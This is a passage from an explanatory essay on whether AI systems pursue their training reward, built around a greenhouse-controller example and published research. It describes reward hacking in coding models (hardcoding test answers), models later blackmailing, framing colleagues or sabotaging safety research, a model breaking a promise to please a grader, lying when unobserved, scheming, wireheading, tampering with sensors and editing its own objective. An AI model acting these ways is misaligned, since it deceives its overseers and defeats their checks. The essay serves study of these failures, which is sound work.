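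If the robot's state also records whether it has already watered a bed, the difficulty disappears, because the reward for watering the second bed can be positive if it hasn't and negative if it has. The limit therefore applies to rewards that leave out relevant facts, and an explicit objective would have the same limit. A planner can't aim at "exactly one bed is wet" if its world model doesn't represent which beds are wet.

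Another result by Abel and colleagues is a bigger problem for reward designers. Even if a task has a suitable reward function in each of two environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in both. Alice may therefore have to know where Bob will work before she can write his reward, whereas the instruction "water exactly one bed" would be the same in either place.

Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases. For each setting they tried, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies best. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports if none does.

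### Translating a goal into rewards can require solving the task

In Stuart Armstrong's *utility versus reward function partial equivalence*, a reward function scores what a system has done and observed, while a utility function scores whole worlds, including facts the system never observes. A system can raise expected utility, but it doesn't receive utility as it would a reward.

If the number of steps is fixed, one can translate in both directions. To get a utility function from rewards, give each world the sum of the rewards that the system would collect in it. To get rewards from a utility function, choose any reference policy, and let V(h) be the expected utility if the system follows that policy after history h. Then set

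R(h) = V(h) − V(h without its last step)

with R(h) = V(h) for the first step. The rewards add up to the final expected utility, whichever reference policy one chose, so the best policy is the same.

The choice of reference policy matters a great deal to a learner, however. Suppose the robot with the watering can has four steps, and worlds where the seedlings end up wet have utility 1. If the reference policy is to keep walking back and forth, V stays at 0 until the robot waters the seedlings, so the only nonzero reward is the 1 it gets for watering them. If the reference policy is the perfect plan, V starts at 1, and the robot gets a reward of -1 as soon as it leaves the tap without filling the can, because it can no longer finish in four steps. The second set of rewards would help a learner far more, but computing them requires already having the perfect plan.

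Even the unhelpful set requires exact probabilities in more complex cases. Armstrong therefore claims the equivalence only for logically omniscient agents, which never miss a consequence of what they know. He suggests that in practice, utility functions are more useful when we know which outcomes we want, and rewards are more useful when we know which local moves are good.

With no limit on the number of steps, the translation from utilities to rewards can fail. Suppose a system chooses between actions a and b forever, and the utility is 1 if it only ever chooses a and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy is "always b", then V is 0 at every point, whatever the system has done so far, so all the rewards are 0 and a learner would have no reason to choose a. If the reference policy is "always a", the first b gets a reward of -1 and the translation works. But reinforcement learning usually gives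 later rewards less weight, so the penalty must be larger the later the first b comes. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a first b at step 100 needs a penalty of about 38,000 to matter as much as a penalty of 1 at the start. The rewards therefore have no bound, even though the utility stays between 0 and 1.

Some cases fall between the two. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a system that never perceives its reward directly but can estimate it by an experiment, which may do harm. For example, a gardening robot whose reward depends on healthy roots might have to dig up a plant to check them.

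### Two objectives and one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to combining several objectives into one number. They were replying to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

Some compromises never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the greenhouse owner scores three plans for harvest and for energy saved, and the plans get (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If harvest has weight w and energy 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). At least one of the outer two totals is always 5 or more, so the middle plan never has the highest total. An owner who judges each plan by its lower score would choose the middle plan.

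That owner's wish still fits into one number, the lower of the two scores. A weighted sum can't express it, but this part of Vamplew and colleagues' case doesn't fully support their title. Using the lower score does cause trouble when the plans run over a season, because the lower of the two season totals isn't always the sum of each day's lower score. The goal then breaks the fifth axiom, though the trivial reward can still express it. Absolute priorities, such as the owner's rule about fire, are harder to express as a single number because they break continuity.

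Their other main argument is that a learner given a single reward of 5 can't tell how much of it came from the harvest and how much from the energy saved, so its old experience is hard to reuse if the owner's priorities change. A learner that stored both scores can recompute the total with the new weights, much as a record relabelled with the temperature it reached stays true when the target changes.

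Keeping the scores apart also makes the trade-off visible to others. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to limit travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property. They don't think the car's engineers should settle the balance alone, since others will bear responsibility for it. Their proposal still uses reward, but learners would receive a list of rewards instead of one.

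### Preferences written as probabilities

Proponents of active inference claim that it needs no reward. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed the theory to explain brains and behaviour. It describes an agent that has a model of its world and keeps its observations close to what the model predicts, either by revising its beliefs or by acting. A goal is represented as something the agent expects. For example, an agent that expects to be warm but feels cold can make its expectation true by moving to the fire.

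To specify a goal, the designer writes down a probability distribution C over states, which sets how often the agent should find itself in each. (Other versions put C on observations. When the agent sees the state directly, the two are the same.) The agent then picks the action with the lowest expected free energy:

G = Σ Q(s) ln( Q(s) / C(s) ) + Σ Q(s) H(s)

Here Q(s) is the predicted probability of state s after the action. The first sum, the risk, measures how far the predicted distribution is from the preferred one, and is zero when they match. The second sum is the ambiguity. H(s) is the entropy of the observations in state s, so it is high where the agent's instruments give noisy readings.

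Suppose the greenhouse can end up at 21 degrees or cold, and the designer sets C to 90% for 21 degrees and 10% for cold. The thermometer is exact at 21 degrees, but in the cold it gives either reading with equal chance, so H there is ln 2, or about 0.69. The agent can leave the heating off, use an old heater that fails one time in ten, or use a new one that never fails.

| Option | Chance of 21 °C | Risk | Ambiguity | G | G if C is 99% and 1% |
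|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 2.30 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 5.30 |
| Old heater | 90% | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| New heater | 100% | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With the first distribution, the agent prefers the old heater because the designer specified a 10% chance of cold. A system that maximises expected reward would choose the new heater if 21 degrees earned a higher reward than cold. The agent also chooses the new heater if the designer changes C to a 99% chance of 21 degrees and a 1% chance of cold.

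Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, make the link to reward explicit by setting C(s) proportional to exp(βR(s)), where R is a reward function and β sets how strongly the agent prefers high rewards. If R is 1 at 21 degrees and 0 in the cold, the 90% in the example corresponds to a β of about 2.2 and the 99% to about 4.6. Substituting this into G gives

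G = −β × (expected reward) − (entropy of the predicted states) + ambiguity + constant

The formula also works in reverse. If C gives every state a nonzero probability, the logarithm of C can serve as the reward. So the mathematics of active inference contains a reward function, along with a bonus for varied outcomes and a penalty for unclear observations. The bonus made the old heater attractive, and it matters less as β grows.

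### A car that expects to reach the summit

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) originally claimed in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* that "we do not need to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". They tested this on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which a car must park on a hill too steep for its engine. The car can only get there by first backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

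Friston and colleagues first specified where the car should be as a probability distribution centred on the parking place at zero speed. They then added artificial forces to the simulated landscape and tuned them until they carried the car there. The agent spent 16 trials in this landscape with its actions switched off, learning to predict the car's motion as random pushes moved it away and the forces brought it back. Afterwards the researchers removed the forces, stopped the learning and switched the agent's actions on. The agent's predictions were wrong because nothing carried the car uphill any more, so it acted to cancel the errors. The car backed up the opposite slope, drove to the parking place and stayed there, even when the researchers added an unexpected force like a strong wind.

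The agent received no reward signal at any stage, so in that sense the claim is correct. But the researchers had an objective and used an optimiser to build it into the training landscape. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that one could say they did all the hard work this way, and that the controlled landscape encodes an implicit cost function. They answer that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". The training resembles a demonstration more than a reward, since the agent experienced the solution before it acted. It also had the correct form of the equations of motion from the start and only had to learn their parameters.

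Friston and Ao make a less sweeping claim in a later paper, *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011). They try to connect the two theories and conclude that optimal policies correspond to prior beliefs about how the states of the environment unfold.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active inference agent behaves exactly as a perfect reward maximiser would. They assume the agent already knows the reward function and the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and they let β grow without limit. If the agent looks only one step ahead, the standard scheme then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. If several actions tie, it chooses the one that leaves the most varied future.

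The standard scheme can go wrong over two or more steps because it compares fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a gardening robot can fetch either a crate of lettuces, which will yield 0.6 kg wherever it plants them, or a closed crate, which is equally likely to hold sun-loving or shade-loving plants. These yield 1 kg in the right place and nothing in the wrong one, and the robot will see which they are when it opens the crate. "Fetch the closed crate, then plant in the sun" has an expected yield of 0.5 kg, as does the same plan with shade, so both look worse than the lettuces. But a robot that waits to see the plants before choosing where to plant them gets 1 kg every time.

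A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, corrects this. It works out the best last action for every situation that might arise, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. With unlimited β this is backward induction, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximises expected reward over any finite number of steps. Their results also cover problems where the agent can't fully observe the state.

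At ordinary values of β, differences remain. The agent aims for a distribution instead of a maximum, as with the old heater, and it has a built-in reason to seek information. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, split expected free energy into pragmatic value, which concerns the goal, and epistemic value, which concerns what the agent would find out. The review *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* notes that reinforcement learning, by contrast, has no built-in mechanism for exploration, so engineers have to add one. The greenhouse learner needed such a mechanism, because it received +1 for leaving the heater off and therefore never tried heating. Engineers can give a reward learner a bonus for information, so this difference is in what the theory includes, not in what each kind of system can do.

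### The same goal in two different machines

Most explicit objectives in the earlier sections are reward functions in the mathematical sense, and the exceptions, such as absolute priorities and limits on averages, are specific enough to list. But the proofs cover only which behaviour is best by each standard, not how a system comes to behave that way. Armstrong assumes agents that are logically omniscient, and Da Costa and colleagues assume agents that know the reward function and the dynamics in advance. Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles of reward, defining a task and guiding a learner toward a solution, and study only the first.

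Suppose the greenhouse planner and the greenhouse learner have the same objective, the value of the harvest minus 1,000 for a fire, and an old heater catches fire if it runs all night. The planner has this fact in its world model, so it can avoid the fire on its first night. A learner that starts with no model, no simulator and no records has no information about the danger until a fire produces the −1,000. After that, the two may behave identically.

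The planner and the learner would differ again if the owner installed a sprinkler system and lowered the cost of a fire to 50. The planner would adapt at once, as it did when the target temperature changed. The learner would receive the new number only after another fire, and by then it would have learned to switch the heater off in the evening.

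## Does training on reward make a system pursue reward?

When the greenhouse owner lowered the penalty for a fire, the learner's reward function changed but its behaviour didn't, so it would be odd to say the learner was pursuing the new reward. The same doubt applies to any system once its training ends.

In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Vladimir Mikulik (2019) distinguishes between being optimised for something and optimising for it. Manufacturers have optimised bottle caps to seal bottles, but a bottle cap doesn't pursue anything. Evolution selected humans for replication. Humans do pursue things, such as starting a family or leaving a legacy, but few care about replication as such. If they did, far more people would donate sperm or eggs. Mikulik loosely calls the goal a system pursues its utility, and argues that this goal can differ from the reward that trained the system.

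Suppose engineers reward an agent for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in training is a red door. They then freeze its parameters and move it to mazes that each have a blue exit and a red object elsewhere. The agent might find the blue exit, or it might walk into walls. It might also go straight to the red object, in which case it has kept its skill at navigating mazes but is using it for something the engineers never meant to reward.

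### What one reward does to a policy

Policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes GRPO, adjust a policy after each action by a rule like this:

θ_new = θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters θ to make that action more likely. The reward r, minus a baseline b such as the average reward, sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The learning rate is α.

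Suppose a greenhouse policy has a single parameter θ and heats with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 it heats half the time, and the gradient of the log-probability of heating is 0.5. Heating earns −1 and leaving the heater off earns −2, so the average reward, which serves as the baseline b, is −1.5. If the policy heats, r − b is 0.5. With a learning rate of α = 1, θ rises to 0.25 and the probability of heating rises to 56%. If all the rewards were four times as large, θ would rise to 1 and the probability would rise to 73%.

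Once the reward has been used to update θ, the policy computes the probability for its next choice from θ alone. A more complex policy would compute it from θ and its observations. The reward doesn't appear in that calculation.

Mikulik concludes that reward can't be the policy's objective, because a system can't pursue something it has no direct access to. This conclusion is too strong, since a treasure hunter can pursue a chest she has never seen. A policy could likewise contain an idea of reward and act on it. But the update rule doesn't give the policy that idea, because it makes rewarded actions more likely regardless of why the policy took them.

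### Turner's case against the reward-seeking machine

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, builds on this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reinforcement learning won't generally produce a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

In his example, a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. While the robot works, its network processes information about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. This gives it a reason to press the button only if it already cares about being updated, and its training has not strengthened that concern. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish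 may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because it can predict that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze and every exit is red, training also selects for reaching red things. Another objection cites theorems showing that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems require the agent to explore everything, but a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

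Turner also argues that a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement, not a statement of how good each outcome is. An engineer may reward a robot for approaching a bin because this helps it learn, even though nobody values a robot being near a bin. For Turner, the question is how the reinforcement changes the system internally.

The argument shows that we can't infer that a system wants reward just because it was trained on reward. It doesn't show that some other goal is more likely, since a policy that aimed at reward would also do well in training. Turner himself notes that training on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, could favor pursuing reward, because thinking about reward helps with all of them, while a fondness for mazes helps only with mazes.

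In 2023 he added a note that the essay applies only to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn a policy without a world model. This limit matters even for the greenhouse, because the original learner picked the action with the highest predicted reward. That is closer to aiming at reward than anything the one-parameter policy above does.

### When reward is the target after all

Some systems use a reward model, a learned predictor of the reward, to choose what to do. For example, a language model can write sixteen answers, score each with a reward model and show the user only the one with the highest score. This procedure is designed to find an answer with a high predicted reward. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo similarly searched for moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and its training had rewarded winning. In such systems, these estimates rank options before the system acts,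 as an explicit objective does.

A second reply is that, even within Turner's limit, a policy-gradient method can produce a network that itself contains a procedure for finding reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and the left one usually gives reward. A network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after someone swaps the levers. A network that has a memory, receives its past rewards as observations, and is trained through many swaps can learn to change levers after a run of failures, and can still do so when its parameters are frozen.

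Suppose the levers have a 1% chance of swapping before each pull, and the good lever gives a reward 90% of the time and the bad lever 10%. A player who starts out sure that the left lever is good should put the chance of a swap at 8% after one failure, 48% after two in a row and 89% after three. The best rule is therefore to change levers after the third failure. A network that has learned this rule follows the reward when it moves to the other lever, even though it was trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method.

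This is a good reason to doubt that the update rule alone settles whether a system pursues reward, but it only shows that this can happen. Whether a given network learns such a procedure depends on its memory, its inputs and how often the rewards changed during training. The network also uses the reward as evidence about the levers, so its behaviour in this game can't show whether it would choose a reward unconnected to any lever.

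### The coin at the end of the level

Mikulik's maze was a thought experiment, but researchers soon observed a real case. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues moved it in 2022, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles on the way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this behavior as a famous example of a system that produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

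This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. But in the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards, so the rewards couldn't determine which goal the agent learned.

Engineers can fix this case by putting coins in different places during training. The same fix may fail if the unwanted goal is reward itself. Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy scores well however much the tasks vary if it correctly predicts what its grader will reward, so training does not penalise it.

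### Language models that cheat on coding tests

Developers often reward language models for writing programs that pass automatic tests. A model can sometimes pass without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. This is called reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned reward hacking during training also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research.

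In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 coding problems and made the tests incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted that the model could cheat by hardcoding the answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for passing.

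To measure misalignment, the researchers used simulated situations unrelated to the coding problems. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In another, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. An automated auditor also probed the model in conversations, which another model scored on eight kinds of bad conduct. The final score is the average of all ten measures.

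The model's misalignment scores rose as it began to cheat. They did not rise in training runs where it never learned to cheat. In other runs, Jose and Stastny used a technique called inoculation prompting. They told the model during training that passing the tests was its only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Those models also cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

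The inoculated and ordinary models were rewarded for the same thing, and both ended up cheating almost every time. But they behaved differently elsewhere, so the rewards alone didn't determine what the models learned. The text around the cheating also mattered, perhaps because it changed what kind of behaviour the cheating counted as.

Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model this reassurance before the reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even in debates and under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55 across four runs) than without them (0.25 to 0.36 across five runs).

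The documents could create a new link more easily than they could break an old one. A different set of documents linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, and this made the cheating models reason that way about ethical questions. A model's statements about a goal are therefore poor evidence of how later rewards will affect the model.

These results come from one model and one set of problems. Jose and Stastny report that a group at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models it tested. The documents also raised the score on the blackmail test before any reward training, though the main result holds without that test.

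### Does a cheating model want reward?

In December 2025, Turner responded to those who took results like these as proof that reward was the target after all. He said "reward hacking" can mean either exploiting a loophole in the task, as when a program contains the test answers instead of a method for finding them, or trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks almost all the evidence from language models is of exploited loopholes, and that his essay was about systems seeking reward for its own sake.

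He doesn't accept a model's written reasoning as proof that it pursues reward either. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating how stories about AI portray machines. It might also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

But Turner has withdrawn part of the 2022 argument. He had reasoned that a system would form other goals before it had a concept of reward, much as children care about their friends before they hear about the brain's reward system. Language models are trained on text about reward before they are trained with it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

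Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested a model's motives without relying on what it writes about them. They changed the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and checked whether its behaviour followed. One copy of the model learned from invented documents that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while a second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

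The method requires the users' preferences to conflict with the grader's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everybody else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users. The researchers also tested the method on models trained to favour a known party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader in three of four coding tests.

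They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

| Model | Belief about the grader | Broke the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Early o3 version | rewards finishing the task | 40% |
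| Early o3 version | rewards honesty | 24% |
| Late o3 version | rewards finishing the task | 87% |
| Late o3 version | rewards honesty | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. More reinforcement learning made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely during the run to side with the grader over other parties, while how it handled conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

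Learning to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to edit their own tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often a model used a given coding style when the grader preferred it than when the grader opposed it. On short tasks, this gap rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' tricks, which suggests the models had learned something broader.

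These results challenge Turner's position more than cheating alone does. The late o3 version normally broke its promise in order to finish the task. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept the promise in 91% of trials and left the task undone, which resembles the behavior Turner describes, choosing reward without a completed task. The resemblance is incomplete because a model might keep a promise for its own sake, and the documents drew attention to honesty. The model also didn't try to seize the reward signal, which Turner's stricter test requires. And Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else.

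The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run on mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Concern with grading has also appeared outside such experiments. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a cyberattack during an evaluation seemed interested mainly in how the evaluation was scored.

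### Byrnes on rewards that teach concealment

Steve Byrnes agrees that a system's goal can differ from its reward, but he doesn't expect developers to manage without reward. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he predicts that artificial general intelligence (AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects) will use some new form of model-based reinforcement learning, as he believes the brain does.

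In such a system, a learned value function scores plans before the system acts. Training makes it approximate future reward, but the two can differ for a plan the system has never tried. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Their brains' reward function would score the drug highly if they took it, but their value function already gives the plan a low score. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, in effect editing their own reward function. An AI system might do the same to the reward function its programmers wrote. The reward function can correct the value function only after the system has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward function.

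Byrnes also worries about rewards that depend only on visible behaviour, because they penalise only the lies that are detected. Suppose an undetected lie scores 5, a detected lie scores -10, honesty scores 0 and the grader detects one lie in five. Lying then scores 2 on average, which is better than honesty. Raising the penalty to 100 would make the average negative, but a system that can tell when the grader is watching would still do best by lying at other times. Byrnes expects a system that learns this to generalise it into scheming, in which it acts cooperative while looking for a chance to do something terrible.

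Byrnes thinks human compassion shows another way. He would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens to get his wife a bubble tea, even if nobody could ever find out, because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. In his account, part of the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when people are present and stops learning when they aren't, so getting away with harm to absent people doesn't teach indifference. Copying this in an AI system would require a reward that depends on what the system is thinking, and he doesn't claim to know how to write one.

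The best reply uses Turner's point about exploration. Reward can strengthen undetected lying only if the system sometimes lies undetected in training, so a system that begins with a firm habit of honesty may never discover that lying is rewarded. Byrnes's argument assumes some early rule-breaking, which is plausible over a long training run but not inevitable. He also applies it to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from predicting text. The inoculated models offer some support for that limit, since what they had read affected what they learned from a reward for visible behaviour. But they had been told that cheating was acceptable, and telling a model that hidden sabotage is acceptable would not make the sabotage harmless.

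A reader of Byrnes's post proposed making the system's goals matter less by giving it a strong aversion to risk and paying it for cooperating. If the value of a payment w is 1 − e^(−w), a certain payment of 2 is worth 0.86 and an 80% chance of seizing a million is worth 0.80, so the system prefers the small payment. The reader claims that this avoids goal misgeneralisation almost entirely. The proposal does avoid the need to know what the system would buy with its payments, but the aversion to risk still has to survive training, and a correct reward function doesn't guarantee that, as CoinRun showed.

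### Disconnecting the reward

Switching off the reward after training does not settle whether a system pursues reward. The one-parameter greenhouse policy would behave the same, because the reward was never an input. So would the CoinRun agent and an agent that had learned to pursue the coin. The lever network would behave differently, since it reads its past rewards. But a language model that has learned to seek graders' approval would not need a working grader to keep doing so, as long as it treats the presence of a grader as possible.

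To find out what a system has learned, researchers have to create situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and Højmark and colleagues did with the documents. Each test distinguishes only between the goals that researchers thought to compare. For example, an agent that goes past red objects to a blue door might be looking for exits, or for anything shaped like a door.

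The same uncertainty applies when a developer gives a reward-trained language model an explicit objective in its instructions. The late o3 version had an explicit task and had made an explicit promise, but its choice between them depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

When a reader suggested some carefully designed goals, Byrnes asked why you would keep a reward function at all if you could write the motivation you want perfectly as program code. You could delete the reinforcement learning and give the motivation directly to the planner. He thinks that code would be hard to write, because somebody would have to identify which parts of a learned world model stand for a human, a shutdown switch or what a human wants.

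## Will a system with an explicit objective leave the measurement alone?

Giving the motivation directly to the planner, as Byrnes imagines, removes the reward, but the objective may still depend on a measuring instrument. If a greenhouse planner's objective is a certain thermometer reading, it can meet that objective by warming the thermometer instead of the greenhouse.

Suppose a lamp hangs beside the sensor. It is too weak to warm the greenhouse, but when it is on, the sensor reads 4 degrees too high. The air is at 18 °C, the target is 21, and the controller can use either the heater or the lamp. As before, the heater adds 2 degrees, and without it the air cools by 1.

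| Action | Air afterwards | Reading afterwards | Error in the reading | Error in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 20 °C | 20 °C | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp | 17 °C | 21 °C | 0 | 4 |

A planner that minimises the predicted error in the reading uses the lamp, while one that minimises the predicted error in the air temperature uses the heater. Using the lamp is measurement tampering, even though neither planner receives a reward. When a system tampers with its own reward, researchers usually call it wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains.

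The second planner behaves well only if its world model represents the air temperature and the reading separately. Suppose engineers train the model to predict readings and give it a single variable called "temperature". After a few trials, it will have learned an effect of +3 for the lamp and +2 for the heater, so the planner will use the lamp even though its objective mentions only temperature. The readings can reveal this mistake. When the lamp goes off, the reading drops at once to 16 degrees because the air has been cooling all along, and a model with only one temperature can't account for the drop.

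V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot arm that works towards a goal photograph, scores actions by how closely the predicted camera features match those of the photograph. If the arm had a print of the photograph and its world model predicted the effect of holding it in front of the lens, doing so would satisfy the objective about as well as finishing the task.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box. Every observation passes through the box before it reaches the agent, and the agent can program the box to alter what it observes. The agents in the paper resemble AIXI, a theoretical design that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to work out what an ideally intelligent agent would do.

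A reward-maximising agent programs the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects from working honestly. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when

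P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work yields 0.8, the agent switches by the time it is 83% sure that the box exists, and it can become that sure by exploring.

Ring and Orseau also consider an agent with a goal and no reward signal. Its utility function checks its observations for signs of success and values earlier success more. This agent programs the box to show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success, which it values more than achieving the goal in reality if that takes longer. An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses the box, since the box can make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing from observations it has invented.

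The goal-seeking agent is the important case for explicit objectives. It has no reward signal to forge, but it can still forge everything else it observes. To do that, it has to replace its view of the world. This leaves it worse off in one way than the reward maximiser, which can replace just the reward and still see the world accurately.

In a further version, the environment can rewrite the agent's program. A reward maximiser with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive, because once the box supplies full reward, the remaining threat is a change to its code. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simplified situation, and they call most of their results arguments rather than proofs.

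### Scoring the whole history

In the same year, Daniel Dewey proposed replacing the reward with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The agent receives no reward from outside, so it gains nothing by forging one. False observations are still a problem, but the function can account for how they arose. For example, it could score "heater on, reading 21" as 1 and "lamp on, reading 21" as 0.

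In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out that a suitable function of this kind exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. The function could stop giving reward as soon as the history departs from that way of acting. They concede that this has little practical use, because a designer who knew the right behaviour in such detail could program it directly. A useful function would have to recognise a warm greenhouse however the system warmed it. Its designer would then have to anticipate every way of fooling the thermometer, including hairdryers and warm hands, because the system would have an incentive to use any she missed.

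### Utility inside a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) describes an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. He does this without listing the ways an agent could tamper with the measurement. He compares the approach to caring about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges their happiness by his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid delusions that stopped him from knowing how they were.

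The environment in his first worked example has three true-or-false variables, which change by a fixed rule that fails 1% of the time. The agent observes two of them and guesses the third at each step. Its utility is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. A delusion box lets it set its own observations.

The agent must first discover that the third variable exists. The two visible variables usually run through a cycle of seven steps, but two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't record the position in the cycle by themselves. If the agent feeds itself invented observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the step it would have reached without the interference. Something outside the observations must therefore record the position. The reading that drops when the greenhouse lamp goes off is also evidence of something outside the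 observations.

Once the agent has learned this model, its expected utility is the probability that it guesses correctly. While it watches the visible variables, it can work out the hidden one exactly. If it uses the box, it can't see when the rule fails, and its guesses gradually become no better than a coin toss. It therefore leaves the box alone, although nothing in its utility function refers to the box.

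This removes the incentive to fake observations when accurate ones help the agent increase its utility. If the environment followed a rule perfectly, an agent that had learned the rule would need no more observations, so it would have no reason to keep them accurate. Hibbard also demonstrates the approach only with examples and doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

The designer has to write the objective before the model exists, so the objective must describe something that the finished model will contain. In the example, the description is "the variable that I can't observe". For a real assistant, it might be "John Smith is healthy". If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps searching, and if several things fit, the objective is ambiguous.

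The model also has to be accurate. In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) argues that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

### Editing the objective

A controller could change its target instead of interfering with the thermometer. Suppose the target of 21 is stored in a file that the controller can edit, and the air is at 17. Changing 21 to 17 reduces the error to zero if the controller evaluates outcomes by the target that will be in the file afterwards. If it uses the present target, the edit scores badly, because the edited controller would keep the greenhouse at 17, which is 4 degrees too cold.

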